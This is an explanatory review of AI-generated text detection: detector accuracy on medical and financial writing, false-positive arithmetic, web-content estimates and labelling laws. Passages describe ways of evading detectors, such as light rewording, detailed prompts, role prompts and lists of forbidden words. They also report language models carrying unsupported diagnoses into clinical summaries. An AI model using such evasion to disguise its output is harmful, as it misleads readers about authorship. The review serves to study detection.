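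Technical vocabulary can make some detection methods less accurate. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) looks at how the language model's uncertainty rises and falls through a text. Human medical writing full of specialist terms showed a pattern similar to that of AI text, so this method would probably produce more false positives on such writing. FourierGPT and RepreGuard had little trouble with PubMed text, so the problem depends on what a detector measures.

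Shen and colleagues tested their detector on HC3 after training it on other collections. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human answers, it caught 97.2% of ChatGPT's financial answers and 82.0% of its medical ones. Adapting the detector with a few examples raised the medical figure to 88.0% and left the financial one unchanged. These are good results, but the ChatGPT answers date from early 2023, and forum posts about investment are very different from analysts' reports.

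Many freely available detectors seem to have more trouble with text from newer models. Li, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FIBER*, tested 14 detectors on 32,000 texts, half written by people and half by four models including ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy ranged from 50.5% to 61.8%, while guessing would give 50%. One detector, Binoculars, scored 58.3% on this set but 85.9% on older text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Only the older set included PubMed questions, but both contained news and stories, so subject matter alone is unlikely to explain the drop. Part of the drop may come from the detection thresholds, because Li and colleagues chose those for the older set after seeing the correct labels.

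Commercial detectors have done much better on text from recent models. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) describes a test of Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human-written texts and 200 texts from three recent models, covering research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news. Both detectors classified all 400 correctly.

### What 105 flagged reports can prove

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when few of the texts are AI-written. If a share p of the texts is AI-written, the detector catches a share s of those, and its false positive rate is f, then the chance that a flagged text is really AI-written is

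$$P(\text{AI}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

When p is close to f, a large part of the flags will be wrong, however good s is.

Li and Yu (2025), in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, ran Pangram on 32,516 financial analyst reports from 2023 and 2024 to find analysts who used AI. Pangram flagged 105 reports, or 0.32%. The table shows how many of those flags would be mistakes at different false positive rates, given that nearly all the reports were human-written.

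| Assumed false positive rate | Expected false flags | Flags left for real AI text | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 98 | 7 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 33 | 72 | 69% |
| 0.01% | 3 | 102 | 97% |

The available measurements don't show which row is closest to the truth. Li and Yu chose Pangram because an earlier evaluation by Jabarian and Imas found that it stayed accurate with a false positive rate of 0.5% or less. A rate of 0.5% would have produced about 163 false flags, more than the total number of flags, so the rate on these reports must have been lower. The test in *Synthetic Sources?* found no false positives in 200 texts, but that result is compatible with a true rate as high as about 1.5%.

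Pangram labelled 29 of the 105 reports fully AI-generated, 9 primarily AI-generated, 34 mixed, and 33 mostly human with some AI text. In a study of university applications, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero rarely labelled human essays "AI", but their false positive rates were much higher when "mixed" also counted as AI use. The 29 "fully AI-generated" labels are therefore the most believable.

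Li and Yu found that about 70% of the flagged reports discussed environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues, compared with 35.5% of the others. A gap this large is unlikely to come from random mistakes, but the flags could still be wrong, because detectors tend to mislabel formulaic human writing and ESG passages are often formulaic.

The study's main analysis compares the recommendations of 59 analysts before and after Pangram first flagged one of their reports. The sample has 811 analysts with an average of 40 reports each. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an analyst who never used AI would have about a 4% chance of at least one flag in 40 reports. Pangram would then wrongly mark roughly 30 analysts as AI users, about half of the 59. Running Pangram on reports from before ChatGPT's release would be a simple way to measure the false positive rate, since nearly every flag would be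 a mistake.

The small number of flags also does not prove that few analysts used AI, because some may have used it only for research. The same limitation applies to the FactSet reports that Xue and colleagues checked for signs of AI writing.

### How much published text is AI-written

Researchers can estimate the total amount of AI text more reliably than they can judge a single document, because they can correct for a detector's average mistakes. If a detector flags a share q of all texts, then

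$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose a detector flags 10% of today's pages and 4% of pages from before language models were common, and catches 90% of AI text. The corrected estimate of the share of today's pages written by AI is (0.10 − 0.04)/(0.90 − 0.04), or about 7%.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate version of this correction in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, which covers 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. They allowed the detectors' error rates to vary by language, site type and text length, and estimated false positives from pages from before 2022. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was lower on government and university sites than on commercial ones. It also varied with how well connected a site was, from 11.6% among the best-connected sites, such as Harvard and the Financial Times,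 to 27.5% among the least connected, which include small businesses and local organisations. Someone who looks up a symptom or a pension rule is therefore more likely to find AI text on an obscure site than on a major one.

In a 2025 paper in *Science Advances*, Kobak and colleagues used word counts instead of a detector to estimate that authors had used language models on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. They looked for words such as "delves" that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT's release. The estimate is a minimum because AI text without those words isn't counted. It covers abstracts rather than whole papers, and includes abstracts where the model only polished the authors' English. The figure is also two years old, and authors may since have learned to avoid those words.

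AI text in clinical records is harder to count because hospitals keep those records private, but researchers can study its effects by adding it to older records. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) did this with MIMIC-III, a set of hospital records from before doctors used language models. The researchers inserted possible diagnoses that the records did not support, then had other language models summarise the result. Some of these diagnoses appeared in the summaries, and standard measures of summary quality did not detect them. A clinician who reviewed 24 pairs of summaries found ten such cases. All ten were still worded as possibilities, but a busy doctor could easily mistake one for an earlier colleague's judgement.

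### Editing and role prompts

Most detectors look for text that a model wrote from start to finish, but doctors and analysts often mix their own writing with a model's. *C-HAT-BENCH* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 detectors on Chinese news, legal, literary and other texts. Average AUROC was 12% lower on three kinds of mixed or guided writing than on text that a model had continued from a short human opening. One detector's AUROC fell by 44%.

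When a model only adjusted the wording of a human text, Binoculars' AUROC fell from 0.874 to 0.626, and that of a detector called BLOOMZ-3B fell from 0.979 to 0.668. These drops are not necessarily failures. If a doctor writes a letter and asks a model to correct the grammar, the facts and reasoning are still the doctor's, and calling the letter AI-written would mislead the patient.

Detailed prompts also made AI text harder to detect. BLOOMZ-3B's AUROC was 0.998 when the prompt only described the task, but 0.771 when it also listed the key content and the conventions of the field. A professional who gives a chatbot the facts of a case and asks for a standard report is writing that kind of detailed prompt.

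Role prompts may also make AI-written text harder to detect. Guo and colleagues used no special prompts for HC3 and warned that a request to write as Shakespeare could defeat their detectors. Morloher and colleagues told their models to write as a local community reporter and to avoid typical AI words such as "delve", and two of their three detectors missed more than half of the resulting articles. The team did not generate the same articles without the role, so the role may have mattered less than the list of forbidden words or the change of subject.

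These studies also don't compare answers written with and without a doctor or adviser role. Such a role usually makes answers longer and more technical. The added length should give a detector more evidence, but technical language can make human and AI text harder to tell apart. The net effect could differ between detectors.

### The cost of each mistake

When a detector wrongly flags human writing as AI-written, a doctor may have a paper rejected, or an analyst may face an accusation that is almost impossible to disprove. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which detectors wrongly flagged up to about 8% of human-written medical manuscripts in some types of journal. If 100 of 1,000 manuscripts were AI-written, a detector that caught all 100 but had an 8% false positive rate would also flag 72 of the 900 human-written ones, or about 42% of all the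 manuscripts it flagged.

Detectors have been more likely to wrongly flag the work of people writing in a second language. In one study, one of seven detectors flagged nearly 98% of English test essays by Chinese students, while essays by native speakers were rarely flagged. The detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, so they were more likely to flag essays with simple, predictable vocabulary. Those tools are now old, but many medical researchers write in English as a second language, so a journal should test any detector on their work before using it.

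A false negative harms the reader if the text is wrong and the reader would have checked it more carefully had it been labeled as AI-written. For example, the text may add unsupported diagnoses to a patient's record. If the text is accurate, failing to detect it may do no harm.

Knowing who wrote a text is a poor way to tell whether it is true, because people make mistakes and models can write accurate answers. A single wrong dose or drug name can also make a medical statement false while hardly changing its style. In *MedFabric* (2026), language models trying to identify fabricated medical statements were right 57% to 60% of the time without reference material and 68% to 91% of the time with a relevant passage to compare against. Without a passage, a model with extra medical training did worse than general ones. An editor or doctor with limited time would therefore usually gain more from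 checking doses, figures and references against sources than from running an AI detector.

### Labelling rules

Labels make detection unnecessary if the people who use AI apply them honestly. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark their systems' output, including text, in a form that software can read, with an exception for tools that only help with standard editing. It also requires organisations to disclose when text they publish on matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. An analyst's report that a brokerage has reviewed and published under its own name would probably need no label.

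Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 has required clinics, hospitals and doctors' practices to add a notice when they use generative AI to write to patients about their health, and to explain how to reach a human. The law exempts messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. China's rules, in force since September 2025, require online services to put visible labels on AI-generated text and hidden ones in the file's data.

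Medical journals rely on authors to be honest about using AI. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, asks authors to disclose how they used it and does not accept a chatbot as an author.

California and the EU both waive the duty to label AI-written messages that a human has reviewed, so a patient cannot assume that a doctor wrote an unlabelled message. The exception makes sense if the doctor really checks the message, but if the doctor only glances at it before approving it, the patient gets neither the warning nor the protection of a proper review.
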